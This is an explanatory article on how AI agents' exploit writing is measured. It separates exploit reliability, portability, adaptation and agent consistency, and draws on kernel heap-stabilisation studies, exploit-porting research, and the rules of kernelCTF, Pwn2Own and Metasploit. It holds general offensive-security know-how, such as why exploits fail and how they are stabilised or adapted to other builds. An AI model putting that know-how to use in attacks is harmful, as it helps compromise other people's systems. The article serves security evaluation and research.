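# Exploit reliability and portability: what tests of AI exploit writing leave unmeasured

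## What does it mean for an exploit to be reliable and portable?

An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to let an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as running the attacker's own code or reading another person's files. Exploits are less dependable than most programs. One may work on the machine where its author built it, fail on the next run, and crash a second machine whose software is a month older. Reliability is how often an exploit works on one exact kind of target, and portability is how well it works across different kinds.

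AI agents, which are language models that run commands, read the results and try again, now write exploits. Reports often summarize this work in a sentence like "the model wrote a working exploit". That sentence leaves out how many attempts the model needed, how often the finished exploit succeeds, which software versions it works on, and what happens to the target when it fails. *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can turn known flaws into attacks, warns against taking reassurance from unreliable exploits: "today's reliability limitations should not be interpreted as durable safety guarantees".

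### From a flaw to an exploit

Red Hat's *Explaining Security Lingo* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that allows an attacker to compromise the security of a system. A definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers weaknesses that someone may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger".

A proof of concept is an input that shows that a vulnerability can be triggered. Often it only crashes the program, and turning it into an exploit can take much more work. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 measurable steps. The first are reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any instructions inside the target. Lee and Brumley tested agents on 41 known bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The eight public models they tested in May 2026 routinely reached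 the faulty code and often crashed the engine, but only one achieved code execution, on a single bug. An Anthropic model that was not yet public achieved it on 18. Newer models have since changed the scores.

Vendors use the phrase "proof of concept" more loosely. The glossary of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, defines it as an exploit that "may not work against the majority of targets". A proof of concept in this sense is already an exploit, but it lacks either reliability or portability, and the definition doesn't settle which. Older versions of CVSS, the standard scale for rating the severity of vulnerabilities, have the same ambiguity. According to CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, exploit code earned the grade "functional" if it worked in most situations where the vulnerability existed, and could earn "high" if it worked in all of them. A "situation" there might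 be another run on the same machine or a different machine. The newest version drops both grades, so the rating no longer indicates how well an exploit works. The top category is now "attacked", which applies once somebody reports an attack on the vulnerability, successful or not, or once a tool exists that makes attacks easier.

Many serious exploits rely on memory corruption, in which a bug lets a program write outside the memory it should be using or keep using memory it has already released. An attacker who controls what ends up in the wrong place can take over the program, but to do that they have to predict how the memory is laid out. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Playing for K(H)eaps* that this is hard in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because other activity on the machine keeps rearranging the memory. Address randomisation makes prediction harder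 still by placing code and data at different addresses each time a program or system starts. It is one of many mitigations, which are defences that make a bug harder to exploit without fixing it.

Much of the research on AI exploit writing deals with N-day vulnerabilities, whose fix is public but has not yet reached every machine. The fix shows where the bug is, so an attacker can work backwards from it, and may have plenty of time to do so. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tracked fixes from the Linux kernel to Google's Pixel phones, which run a version of that kernel. The eight fixes that arrived during the study took a median of 181 days. The machines still at risk run many different builds of the same software, and an exploit that works on one build may fail on all the others.

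### Four different quantities

Reliability is the share of runs in which one unchanged exploit succeeds against one target configuration, with each run starting fresh. The configuration includes the target's software version and build, settings, defences and hardware. Researchers working on automatic exploit generation long paid little attention to reliability. Zeng and colleagues point out that earlier researchers looked for exploits with any success rate above zero. By that standard, an exploit that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would count as working, just as one that never fails would.

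Portability is how well one unchanged exploit works across a range of target configurations. An exploit can work every time on one build and fail on every other. John Lambert of Microsoft said on the podcast Darknet Diaries that an exploit written for the English version of Windows may fail on the Chinese version, because the two differ slightly inside. A claim about portability means little unless it names the range. For example, *Researchers Uncover iPhone Spyware Capable of Penetrating Millions of Devices* (Vicens, 2026) reports that an exploit called DarkSword can steal data from iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.6.2. An exploit with that range might work every time on each version or one time in fifty, because the range doesn't measure how often the exploit succeeds.

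When researchers have replayed old attacks on other versions, most have failed. *CrossPloit* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) took proofs of concept for 45 vulnerabilities in Python web software and confirmed that 149 older releases, which public databases did not list as affected, were vulnerable. The unchanged proof of concept worked on 22 of them. *ReproShift* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that crash the Linux kernel on other kernel versions, and the unchanged program reproduced the same crash in 19 of 107 moves between versions. Neither figure is a rate for exploits in general, because the web releases all predated the earliest version on any list and the kernel programs only had to cause a crash. An exploit that has to take control of a kernel depends on more details of its target, so it would probably fail more often on other versions.

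A failed replay doesn't mean the target is safe, because the attacker can adapt the exploit by reworking it for a new target configuration. Adaptation can be measured by how often it succeeds and how much money or working time it takes. CrossPloit gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. One public input ties up Django 5.0 but has no effect on Django 4.0, while a different input to the same routine keeps 4.0 busy for seven seconds. The best AI agent that Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tested produced a working replacement for 58.3% of the 127 releases on which the original proof of concept failed. Liu and colleagues' tool, which uses a language model to rework exploits, raised the number of successes from 19 to 57. If adaptation usually succeeds and takes little money or time, poor portability protects targets only briefly.

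Agent consistency is the share of independent attempts in which an AI agent produces a working exploit. It differs from reliability, which is a property of the exploit. If an agent succeeds in only one attempt out of ten, but the exploit it writes works every time it is run, the agent's consistency is 10% and the exploit's reliability is 100%. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested agents on Android apps in 250 combinations of agent, app and test conditions, with two attempts from scratch at each. Both attempts produced a successful attack in 47 combinations, and only one did in another 30.

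In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately weak server. The least consistent model broke into everything in 25 of its runs, and the most consistent did so in 85. The models were older and the break-ins were easy (a weak password, a file server open to anyone), so these success rates are weak evidence about today's agents. An outage at one provider also cut short 39 of its model's runs, which explains part of the spread. Still, a single run of any of these models would have been a poor predictor of its other 99.

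Aftershock shows that one study can produce several accurate but very different success rates. Shehada and Qian's agent tried to exploit 38 bugs in the Android kernel and succeeded with 17. This rate measures success across bugs, not the agent's consistency, because each bug got one attempt. The researchers then tested each finished exploit in ten fresh-instance trials, each on a newly started target that the agent could neither inspect nor prepare. The median exploit succeeded in nine trials, after the agent had gone back to improve five of the weaker exploits, and the worst succeeded in one. Finally, the agent adapted each exploit to two other kernel builds, and all 34 adaptations passed a check on the new build.

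### A worked example

Suppose that an agent produces an exploit in 2 of 3 attempts, and that each exploit it produces works in 90% of runs on version A of some program. Start a fresh attempt and run whatever comes out of it once. The chance of success is

2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6

or 60%. A test that grades every attempt by a single run will tend towards this figure, and the figure hides where the failures come from. An agent that always delivers an exploit, but one that works in only 60% of runs, would score the same.

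An attacker would prefer the first agent. A failed attempt at writing an exploit happens on the attacker's own machine, where no one else sees it, while a failed run happens on the victim's. So the attacker can let the first agent try three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one yields an exploit is 1 − (1/3)³, about 96%, and one run against the victim then succeeds about 87% of the time. More attempts raise this towards a limit of 90%. Extra attempts with the second agent don't help, because every exploit it writes is 60% reliable.

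If some machines run version B, on which the exploit always fails, agent consistency on the original task is still 2 in 3 and reliability on version A is still 90%. Portability changes, because the exploit works on only one of the two versions. If half of all machines run each version and the attacker can't tell them apart, a run against a random machine succeeds 45% of the time instead of 90%. The chance that a fresh attempt by the agent produces a working exploit, and that the exploit then succeeds on a single run, drops from 60% to 30%. Someone who saw only the drop from 60% to 30% might conclude that the agent had got worse, when it is as good as before.

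The agent may then adapt the exploit to version B. If it succeeds, the result is a new exploit, and its reliability would have to be measured separately because the 90% applies only to the exploit for version A.

### When a run fails

Some failures set the attacker back much more than others. A safe failure leaves the target running, so the attacker can try again. A fatal failure crashes the target or otherwise prevents another try. Suppose an exploit works half the time. If its failures are safe and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds is about 94%. If the first failure is fatal, the attacker's chance of success stays at 50%.

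Metasploit is a widely used toolkit for testing a system's defences by attacking it. Its *Definition of Module Reliability Side Effects and Stability* requires each new attack module to carry separate labels for reliability and stability. The reliability label describes whether the module works every time or might fail on the first attempt. The stability labels range from modules that should not crash anything to modules that may bring down the whole operating system and leave it down. In between are modules that may crash a service which then restarts by itself, giving the attacker a second chance, although the crash may already have left a trace.

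When an exploit crashes its target, the attacker can lose the target and also alert the victim. EternalBlue, a Windows exploit built by the US National Security Agency, often crashed its targets early on. The blue screens might have alerted victims, who could then have found the exploit and used it against the United States, according to a Washington Post account relayed in emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to Fish DOD with Dynamite* (2017). Defenders can also use crashes to discover attacks. In September 2008, Lambert found unfamiliar attack code in one of the error reports that Windows machines send to Microsoft. It led a colleague to a vulnerability that attackers were already using and that a worm could have used to spread. Crash evidence is seldom this clear. iVerify's *Nickname Vulnerability Report* treats a very rare iPhone crash, which made up less than 0.001%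 of the crash logs from nearly 50,000 devices, as a sign of attempted exploitation. Apple strongly denies that anyone used the bug maliciously, according to Orr's *iMessage flaw may have allowed for zero-click targeted attacks* (2025).

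## Why does an exploit that worked once fail on another run or another machine?

A memory-corruption exploit works only if the target's memory is arranged as the exploit's author expected. Part of that arrangement depends on what the machine is doing at the time, so it can change from one run to the next and make the exploit unreliable. Another part depends on how the vendor built and configured the software, which limits the exploit's portability.

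### Two runs on the same build

Address randomisation is the simplest source of variation, because it makes an exploit with a hard-coded address miss nearly every time. Exploits usually get round this by first making the target leak an address, but the leak can fail too. Tests can also overstate reliability, because the kernel's address changes only when the machine restarts. If a test runs an exploit ten times without a restart, an exploit that guessed the address by luck could succeed every time and look perfectly reliable.

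Other programs on the machine are a harder problem. The kernel hands out slots from a pool of memory, called the heap, to whichever part of the system needs one. If a bug makes the kernel keep using a slot after releasing it, an attacker has to fill that slot with their own data before anything else takes it. If a bug writes past the end of a slot, the attacker needs a particular object to be in the next slot.

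Zeng and colleagues watched what the Linux kernel did while exploits ran, and identified four ways in which this goes wrong:

- Other programs may have shuffled the free slots before the exploit starts, so that the author's assumptions about the layout are wrong from the beginning.
- The kernel may pause the exploit halfway to give another program a turn, and that program may take the slot.
- The kernel may move the exploit to a different processor core. Each core has its own list of free slots, so the exploit then draws from the wrong list.
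- The kernel postpones some memory operations, and the attacker can't see exactly when they happen. A longer wait makes it more likely that the operation has finished, but it also gives other programs more time to interfere.

A race condition is a bug that appears only when two operations overlap in a certain order. The attacker can start both operations but only partly controls when each one runs, so the exploit may need many tries.

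### Success rates on idle and busy machines

To measure how much all this hinders an attacker, Zeng and colleagues collected public exploits for 17 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. They also interviewed 11 experts (four professional exploit developers and seven academic researchers), who had written an average of 24 complete kernel exploits each. The interviews covered five techniques for stabilising an exploit, or making it succeed more often. For each vulnerability, the team built one exploit with no stabilisation and further versions that each added one technique.

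They put every vulnerability into the same kernel version, ran each exploit 5,000 times in a virtual machine, and compared an idle system with a busy one. On the busy system, a web-server benchmark kept the processors about 81% occupied. For one common slot size, background memory operations rose from about one per second on each core to almost 58,000. A run counted as finished only when it had succeeded or crashed the kernel, so the failures in these figures are all kernel crashes.

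The plain exploits succeeded in an average of 51.7% of runs on the idle system and 25.5% on the busy one. The effect of load varied widely between exploits. One exploit's success rate fell from 96.06% to 0.28%, while another's fell only from 97.64% to 93.70%. A third's rose slightly, from 13.82% to 18.34%. Testers therefore can't estimate an exploit's reliability on a busy machine by applying a standard reduction to its success rate on an idle one.

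Zeng and colleagues then devised a new technique and combined it with three existing ones, leaving out any that a particular exploit couldn't use. They report that the combination raised the average success rate over both systems from 38.61% to 90.94%, a relative improvement of 135.53%. Out of every 100 runs, about 61 failed before and 9 failed afterwards.

A relative improvement depends on the starting success rate. On the idle system, the combination raised the average success rate by 45 percentage points, a relative gain of 87%. On the busy system, it raised the average by 60 points, but the relative gain was 233% because the starting rate was low. An exploit that already works 90% of the time can't improve by more than 11% in relative terms.

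The starting point was also artificially low, because the researchers had built the plain exploits without any stabilisation. The exploits that security researchers had published make a fairer comparison, and 12 of the 17 were complete enough to test. Zeng and colleagues report that their combination succeeded 91.15% of the time, against 54.30% for the published exploits, a relative improvement of 67.86%. But their results for the individual exploits show that the 91.15% is an average over both systems, while the 54.30% is an average for the busy system alone. Averaged over both systems, the rates are 91.2% and 67.0%, a relative improvement of about 36%.

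| Average success rate | Idle | Busy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exploits (17) | 51.7% | 25.5% | 38.6% |
| Combined techniques (same 17) | 96.8% | 85.1% | 90.9% |
| Published exploits (12) | 79.7% | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| Combined techniques (same 12) | 97.7% | 84.7% | 91.2% |

Even with the combination, one exploit that never succeeded on the busy system without stabilisation succeeded in only 0.76% of runs. Another fell from 98.50% on the idle system to 92.14%, because the extra activity that helps weak exploits can disrupt one that already works well.

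Many of the experts' beliefs about stabilisation turned out to be wrong. Seven of the 11 thought that one popular technique, which tries to put the heap into a predictable state before the attack, would help with every type of heap bug. On the idle system it helped 8 exploits and harmed 9, although one expert had said it could do no harm. The success rate of one exploit fell from 97.64% to 0.10%. Eight of the experts had never heard of another technique, which improved 15 of the 17 exploits on the idle system.

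Zeng and colleagues list 17 of these opinions and judge 13 of them wrong. Some of their verdicts are harsh. For example, they reject the belief that a third technique works for all types of heap bug, although it raised the success rate in 31 of 32 tests. But the experts' larger errors are serious enough that their opinions on what makes an exploit reliable can't replace running the exploit many times.

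The success rates may not apply to current systems. The vulnerabilities date from 2010 to 2018, and all the tests used one kernel version and one artificial load. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that real machines mix quiet and busy periods.

*SyzBridge* (Zou, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides later evidence on background activity. Google's syzbot, an automatic bug finder, mostly tests the development version of the Linux kernel on machines with few other programs running. For many of the bugs it finds, it produces a small program that triggers the crash. Zou and colleagues ran these programs on Ubuntu, Fedora, Debian and SUSE, which are complete operating systems with many background services, though they didn't vary the load in a controlled way.

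Researchers examined by hand 80 combinations of bug and operating system in which the faulty code was present. The crash program worked in 18 of them. Background activity contributed to 13 of the 62 failures, either because a service was already using something the program needed or because the activity upset the timing of a race condition.

Whether a program succeeds can depend on how long the test lets it keep trying. The crash program for one of the race bugs worked on the bare system without repetition but failed on the full ones. When the researchers ran it in a loop, it succeeded in less than a second. Two other programs failed even with ten minutes of repetition, but with a limit of 24 hours, one succeeded after an hour and the other after 23 hours. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed would consider all three usable.

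### Two builds of the same software

An exploit may fail every time if the software itself differs. One reason is that many exploits reuse fragments of the target's own code and depend on recorded positions for those fragments, which are set when the program is compiled. Randomisation usually moves the whole kernel as a block and leaves the distances inside it unchanged, so a single leaked address can be enough to locate everything else. In another build those distances are different, and the same calculation gives the wrong address.

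Data layout also changes between kernel versions, because developers regularly add, remove and reorder fields in the kernel's data structures. An exploit that overwrites a particular field must write to its exact location. *AEM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an exploit that failed because its target field had moved by eight bytes between two versions.

They also measured how common such failures are. Of 78 exploits for Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2021, about 80% were each written for a single kernel version. The researchers got 28 of the 78 working, spending at least 24 hours of human work on each, and then ran them unchanged on other kernels with the same vulnerability. Of the 182 combinations of exploit and kernel, 92 succeeded and 90 failed.

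In all of these combinations, the exploit could still trigger the bug. The failures came later, when the exploit had to turn the bug into control over the kernel. Jiang and colleagues counted a success once the exploit reached the decisive step, such as redirecting the kernel to an address of the attacker's choice. Compiled-in addresses often matter only after that point, when the kernel jumps to the chosen address and the expected code has to be there. The share of complete attacks that would have worked unchanged is therefore probably lower than 92 in 182.

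Jiang and colleagues built a tool that automatically adjusts an exploit to a new kernel, and it repaired 56 of the 90 failures. Of the repaired cases, 53 involved a change in the layout of data and 10 involved a change in how the kernel's code behaved (7 involved both). For example, one exploit overwrote a lock with junk as a side effect. The older kernel reset the lock and carried on, while the newer one waited for it to open and never reached the faulty code.

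In another 23 cases, the exploit's whole strategy was impossible on the new kernel. Memory management was the obstacle in 10 of them. The kernel sorts objects into separate pools, partly by size, and an exploit that replaces one object with another needs both to come from the same pool. If one of them is slightly larger in the new kernel, it may end up in a different pool. Configuration was the obstacle in 6 cases, for instance where the exploit had to overwrite data that newer kernels made read-only. In the remaining 7, the kernel lacked a data structure or function the exploit relied on.

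Changes to the allocator, the part of the kernel that hands out memory, can also make published techniques obsolete. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to exploit a Linux kernel with a widely known type of object. The attempt failed because the kernel now keeps that object in its own pool, and a second approach failed for a similar reason. The agent made progress only after a human expert explained how the allocator was arranged. The paper also notes that FreeBSD, another operating system, ships without kernel address randomisation by default, which removes one of the obstacles described above.

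Different hardware can make an exploit fail. Code written for an Intel processor won't run on the ARM processor in a phone, and three of the exploits that Jiang and colleagues tested needed several processor cores. Smaller differences may have little effect. Zeng and colleagues repeated their measurements with four cores instead of two and with twice the memory, and saw no significant change in how well the stabilisation techniques worked.

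The target may also not have the bug, even if its version number suggests that it does. Vendors often copy individual security fixes into older versions of their software (backporting). They also leave out parts of the kernel that their customers don't need. In 41 of the 62 failures that Zou and colleagues examined, the system contained the faulty change but lacked other code that the bug required, so no adjustment to the program could have helped.

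Counting unaffected systems as failures makes exploits look more fragile than they are, which matters when reading the main result of the researchers' larger test of 230 bugs. On average, each operating system crashed on only 19.1% of the bugs when the program ran with administrator rights. But in 120 of the 200 combinations of bug and system that the researchers sampled for closer study, the system didn't contain the faulty change.

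### One vulnerability on three kernels

Kim, Lee and Yun, a team at KAIST in South Korea, had to deal with several of these differences at once. Google's kernelCTF program pays researchers for working exploits against Linux kernels that it hosts, and in 2023 it offered three kinds of target. The team's paper, *One shot, Triple kill*, describes how they broke into all three through a single vulnerability in the kernel's packet-filtering code. The first target ran version 6.1.31, from a long-term support branch. The second ran the older, 5.15-based kernel of Google's Container-Optimized OS. The third ran a 6.1 kernel with experimental defences that Google had added to make this type of attack harder.

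An attacker could exploit the bug in several ways. Some required winning a race, and the team avoided these because the race was "quite unreliable (or impossible?)". They found a way that didn't require a race and built an exploit for the first target.

That exploit wouldn't work on the second target, because the two kernels group objects in memory differently. Since version 5.18, the kernel has kept packet-filtering objects in separate pools, along with the objects that the team had used to replace them. The older kernel keeps packet-filtering objects in the general pools, so the team had to find another type of object that also comes from those pools and change much of the exploit to match. They could reuse the last part, which takes over the system once the attacker controls the kernel.

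The first exploit ran unchanged on the third target, which had the most defences. The team's slide reads "Exploit just worked". Google had added three defences. One blocked a technique that the exploit didn't use. Another separated fixed-size objects from variable-size ones, but this exploit used only variable-size objects, so they all stayed together.

The third defence helped the attackers. The exploit damages the kernel's list of free slots, and on an ordinary kernel the next request for memory from that list would cause a crash. The hardened kernel detected the damaged entry and replaced it with an empty one, so the system kept running. Kim and colleagues point out that this makes the exploit more stable and lets an attacker retry after a failed attempt.

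This result would have been hard to predict from a description of the targets. The exploit needed no additional work for the kernel with the extra defences, but the older kernel without them required a substantially different exploit. Whether an exploit carries over depends on the features it uses, and a target can be newer or better defended without changing any of them.

The case also shows how backporting affects which machines are vulnerable. The fix was public on 8 June 2023, when developers added it to the main version of the kernel. The team wrote the exploits for the first two targets on 20 and 21 June, and the fix reached the long-term branches on 21 June. From then on, version 6.1.35 was safe but 6.1.31 was still vulnerable, and the first safe version in the 5.15 branch was 5.15.118. An attacker who knew only that a machine ran "Linux 6.1" couldn't have known whether the exploit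 could work.

### How often an exploit survives a move

Researchers have measured this for several kinds of software. Most ran old exploits unchanged on other vulnerable versions, and all tried to repair exploits that failed.

| Study | What the researchers moved | Worked unchanged | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Linux kernel exploits, up to the decisive step | 92 of 182 (51%) | 56 of 90 (62%), by an automatic tool |
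| Nguyen-Huu and colleagues | Attacks on Python web software | 22 of 149 (15%) | 74 of 127 (58%), by the best AI agent |
| Chen, Zhan and colleagues | Attacks on Java libraries | 11,931 of 14,378 (83%) | 1,885 of 2,447 (77%), by hand |
| Chen, Xue and colleagues | Attacks on Java libraries | Not part of the test | 580 of 689 (84%), by a tool with a language model |

The Java figures come from *A Large-scale Empirical Study on the Generalizability of Disclosed Java Library Vulnerability* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) and *Diffploit* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The larger study ran 259 exploits against the version histories of 128 libraries. Its result contradicts the usual assumption that exploits are tied to one version, at least for Java libraries. Even the failures were often superficial. In 1,769 of the 2,447 failures, the exploit didn't run at all with the other version of the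 library, for instance because a function had been renamed. In the remaining 678, it ran but didn't trigger the flaw.

The difference between 83% for Java and 15% for Python is probably due largely to which versions each study tested. The Java researchers tested every vulnerable release, including many that were nearly identical to the one the exploit was written for. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tested only releases older than any that the public databases listed as affected. In a pilot study, they tried to adapt attacks to still older releases, and their success rate fell from about 62% at one release back to 6% at ten releases back, mostly because the oldest releases didn't contain the flaw.

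Repair rates also depend on which failures the researchers count. Jiang and colleagues report an 83.5% success rate for their tool, excluding the 23 cases in which the original strategy couldn't work. That is a fair way to judge the tool, but the 62% rate, which includes those cases, is more useful to a defender who wants to know whether an attacker can reuse an exploit. A skilled attacker might still find a new strategy for some of the excluded cases.

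The Python figure of 58%, by contrast, might be too high for a complete set of vulnerable releases. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues gave the AI agents 127 tasks, all of which a person had already solved within an hour. In another 53 releases the flaw seemed reachable, but neither of the two people who tried could produce a working attack. *Diffploit*'s 689 tasks came from only 30 exploits, so many of the tasks must have been very similar. The tool succeeded with 23 of the 30 exploits.

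Adaptation was fairly quick in most of these studies. People in the Python pilot took a median of 17 minutes when they succeeded. Jiang and colleagues' kernel tool took about two and a half hours for the median exploit and almost 90 hours for one of them. Much of the speed comes from starting with a working exploit. When Nguyen-Huu and colleagues withheld the original attack and the description of its environment from one agent, its success rate fell from 50.4% to 15.0%.

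All the studies in the table score each combination of exploit and version as a success or a failure, so an exploit that works in 95% of runs on its original target but only 20% on a new one could count as a full success. Zeng and colleagues measured success rates in detail, but only on a single kernel version. An attacker would need to know both an exploit's success rate and how it changes across versions.

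### Flaws that do not depend on memory layout

Most of the causes of failure described so far apply to memory corruption. A logic flaw is a mistake in a program's rules, such as a missing permission check, that lets an attacker make a request the program should refuse. Exploiting one may not require guessing an address or claiming a particular memory slot, in which case the same request gets the same response on every run.

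Dirty Pipe, a Linux kernel flaw that Max Kellermann disclosed in March 2022, let an ordinary user overwrite files that they had permission only to read. The kernel failed to clear an old setting, so it wrote the user's data into its cached copy of the file. An attack needed only a short series of ordinary requests to the kernel. It didn't have to win a race, predict the layout of the heap or know any kernel addresses, so essentially the same program worked on many different systems. The attacker still had to choose a file that would give them control once overwritten, and a file that was a good choice on a server might not exist on a phone.

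The type of flaw alone doesn't determine whether an exploit works on another kernel, though. Jiang and colleagues tested two exploits for the same Linux kernel logic flaw, which lets an attacker write to memory. One exploit ran unchanged on all 11 other vulnerable kernels in the test. The other depended on a field that kernel developers later removed from a data structure, and the automatic tool couldn't port this exploit to four of the kernels. Eleven exploits for memory-corruption bugs reached the decisive step unchanged on all the other vulnerable kernels.

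An exploit for a logic flaw can avoid most of the variation between runs and still fail on other versions of the software. The web software flaws that Nguyen-Huu and colleagues studied include database injection and access to files outside the permitted folder. Attacks on these flaws don't depend on memory layout, yet the unchanged attacks usually failed on older releases. Of the 127 attacks that people had to adapt, 58 needed a different function or module, 41 needed different input, and 29 had to reach the flaw by another route.

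## How reliable must an exploit be in practice, and what happens when it is not?

Nobody has set a common standard for a reliable exploit. Google pays extra for Linux kernel exploits that work in 90% of runs, while the hacking contest Pwn2Own pays for an exploit that works once in three tries. The requirements differ partly because they serve different purposes. Google wants to find out which attacks get past its defences, security testers want to avoid crashing a customer's servers, and Microsoft wants to help customers decide which updates to install first. Criminals and spies don't publish requirements, but some of their attacks have failed in public, and those failures show what an attacker risks by using an unreliable exploit.

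### Google's reward programs

In Google's kernelCTF program, an entrant starts as an ordinary user on a machine that Google hosts and has to read a secret, called the flag, that only the administrator can see. Capturing the flag once is enough to enter. Google's published rules set a base reward of $21,337 and add a $10,000 reliability bonus if an automatic check finds that the exploit steals the flag in at least 90% of runs. Exploits that need Google to supply the kernel's randomised address can't earn this bonus.

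The rules don't state how many runs the check makes. An exploit that works 80% of the time would have a 38% chance of scoring 90% or better in ten runs, but less than a 1% chance in 100 runs. Google also allows "a sane amount of re-runs". If an entrant could take the best of three ten-run checks, the same exploit would earn the bonus about 76% of the time. The rules don't mention background activity either, although load halved the average success rate of Zeng and colleagues' plain exploits.

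On a second target, which had experimental defences, Google accepted only exploits that worked at least 70% of the time. One of those defences spreads memory requests at random over several copies of each memory pool. An exploit that relied on guessing the right copy would occasionally succeed without beating the defence, and a minimum success rate excludes such exploits.

These rules date from when the main target ran Linux 6.1, and the program has changed since. *I Missed One TLB Shootdown* (Anand, 2026) describes an attack on the target, which by then ran Linux 6.12.96. According to Zero Day Engineering's *Linux Kernel*, a glossary for vulnerability researchers, Google no longer pays for exploits against the hardened target. If so, the 70% requirement has probably lapsed too.

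Google still seems to pay the 90% stability bonus. Rankiteo's *New “Bad Epoll” 0-Day Vulnerability Allows Root Access on Linux Servers* reports a kernelCTF reward of at least $71,337 in 2026. That figure equals the base reward plus the three bonuses in the older rules: $10,000 for stability, $20,000 for a previously unknown bug and $20,000 for not using a kernel feature that many exploits rely on. The match is only indirect evidence, because Google may have changed the individual amounts.

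The exploit that earned this reward reportedly works about 99% of the time, although it has to win a race that is only six instructions wide. Losing the race doesn't crash the kernel, so the exploit can try again. The 99% applies to a whole run, and a single try may succeed far less often. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also states how many tries a run may contain.

A captured flag, by contrast, shows only that the exploit worked once. Anand, who writes kernel exploits as a hobby, captured a flag but declined to give a success rate because the public record doesn't contain one. Google asks entrants to state how stable their exploits were in their own tests, but those figures may not hold elsewhere. A reader of the security company Calif's blog ran one of its kernelCTF exploits on local copies of two targets. The exploit's notes gave a 100% success rate, but the reader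 reported that it crashed the kernel most of the time. Calif replied on another site, and one comment isn't enough to tell whether the exploit or the reader's setup was at fault.

The program doesn't measure portability. Entrants who attack several targets submit a separate exploit folder for each. Kim and colleagues effectively had to write a separate exploit for an older kernel, since they rewrote much of the original. Google replaces the main target's kernel every two to four weeks and pays only for the first successful entry on each version. This rewards speed on one exact build and gives entrants no financial reason to make an exploit work on neighbouring ones.

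Google launched a similar program, v8CTF, in October 2023 for exploits against Chrome's V8 engine. Google wrote in *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud* (2023) that it wanted to test new defences on real exploits, and it accepted exploits for bugs that were already public. To qualify for the $10,000 reward, an exploit had to succeed in at least 80% of runs and take less than five minutes on average, according to Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM*.

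Limiting the average run to five minutes gives the 80% success rate a definite meaning. Without a time limit, an exploit that fails safely can reach almost any success rate by trying for long enough. The kernel program that Zou and colleagues left running for 23 hours eventually succeeded this way. Even with the limit, the 80% rate applies only to a single version of V8, the one that Google has deployed on its servers.

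### Three tries at Pwn2Own

At Pwn2Own, a contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, contestants attack browsers, phones, servers and other products on site, using vulnerabilities that the vendors don't yet know about. At the May and October 2026 contests, prizes went up to $300,000, and each contestant had up to three attempts of ten minutes each, all within half an hour.

This is a much lower standard than 90% reliability. If the attempts are independent, an exploit that works 54% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, and one that works 20% of the time has a 49% chance. After a crash, a contestant usually loses only one attempt, while a real attacker might lose the target.

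Contestants may also use part of the half hour to change their exploit after a failure. The exploit that succeeds on the third attempt might therefore differ from the one that failed on the first, so even a full record of attempts wouldn't give the reliability of one unchanged exploit.

Contestants have a reason to make their exploits more reliable than the minimum. When several people register for one target, the organisers draw the order at random and the first to succeed takes the prize, so anyone who fails three times gives the next contestant a chance to win it. But an exploit has to work only on the software versions and configurations that the organisers tell contestants about during registration.

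### What exploit buyers have asked for

Private buyers rarely publish their terms. Zerodium, a broker that bought previously unknown exploits for resale, mainly to governments, was an exception. In September 2015 it offered $1 million for an attack that could take full control of iPhones and iPads running iOS 9, starting from a web page or a text message. The attack had to work reliably and silently on a list of devices that covered several generations of iPhone and iPad.

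Zerodium's general terms tied an exploit's price to its quality. The criteria included reliability, the range of versions and processor types the exploit supported, and whether the attacked program kept running afterwards, which makes a victim less likely to notice. Zerodium was willing to pay for portability, which Google's programs and Pwn2Own don't reward. However, the terms gave no percentage for "reliably", and outsiders can't see how the company tested what it bought.

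### Metasploit's ranks and labels

Professional security testers often attack systems while their customers are using them. Rapid7 (2012), the company behind the attack toolkit Metasploit, recommended that testers use its exploit ranking to help keep those systems stable. According to Rapid7's *Using Exploits*, a guide to the commercial version of the toolkit, testers choose a minimum rank before they launch automated attacks, and a high setting restricts the tool to exploits that are unlikely to crash anything.

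Metasploit describes its seven exploit ranks as an order of reliability, but they don't all use the same criterion. The top rank, "excellent", is for exploits that never crash the service they attack. Memory-corruption exploits almost never get it. The next three ranks depend largely on how an exploit handles different versions of its target. A "great" exploit typically detects the version, a "good" one assumes the most common version, and a "normal" one works reliably but only on a less common version that it can't reliably detect.

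Only the bottom three of Metasploit's exploit ranks specify success rates. An "average" exploit works at least half the time on common platforms, and a "low" one works less than half the time. The last rank, "manual", covers exploits that work 15% of the time or less and are in effect a way to crash the target. Developers also use this rank for modules that do nothing useful until the user configures them, so a "manual" exploit might work every time for a user who knows the target.

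A single rank therefore combines reliability, portability and the consequences of failure. An exploit that works every time on a rare version ranks below one that picks its target automatically, and the rank doesn't show how often either succeeds. The definitions also don't specify a number of test runs.

Metasploit's newer reliability and stability labels, described earlier, separate some of these things. One label marks modules that are unreliable, for instance because they work only once. Another marks modules that may have to wait for an outside event, such as a restart or a click by the user. Developers also have to declare side effects, such as locked accounts or traces in logs, which can give an attacker away even when the attack succeeds. None of the labels includes a percentage. Each label also applies to the whole module, even though a module can contain settings for several versions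 of the target and may work better on some than on others.

### Microsoft's forecasts

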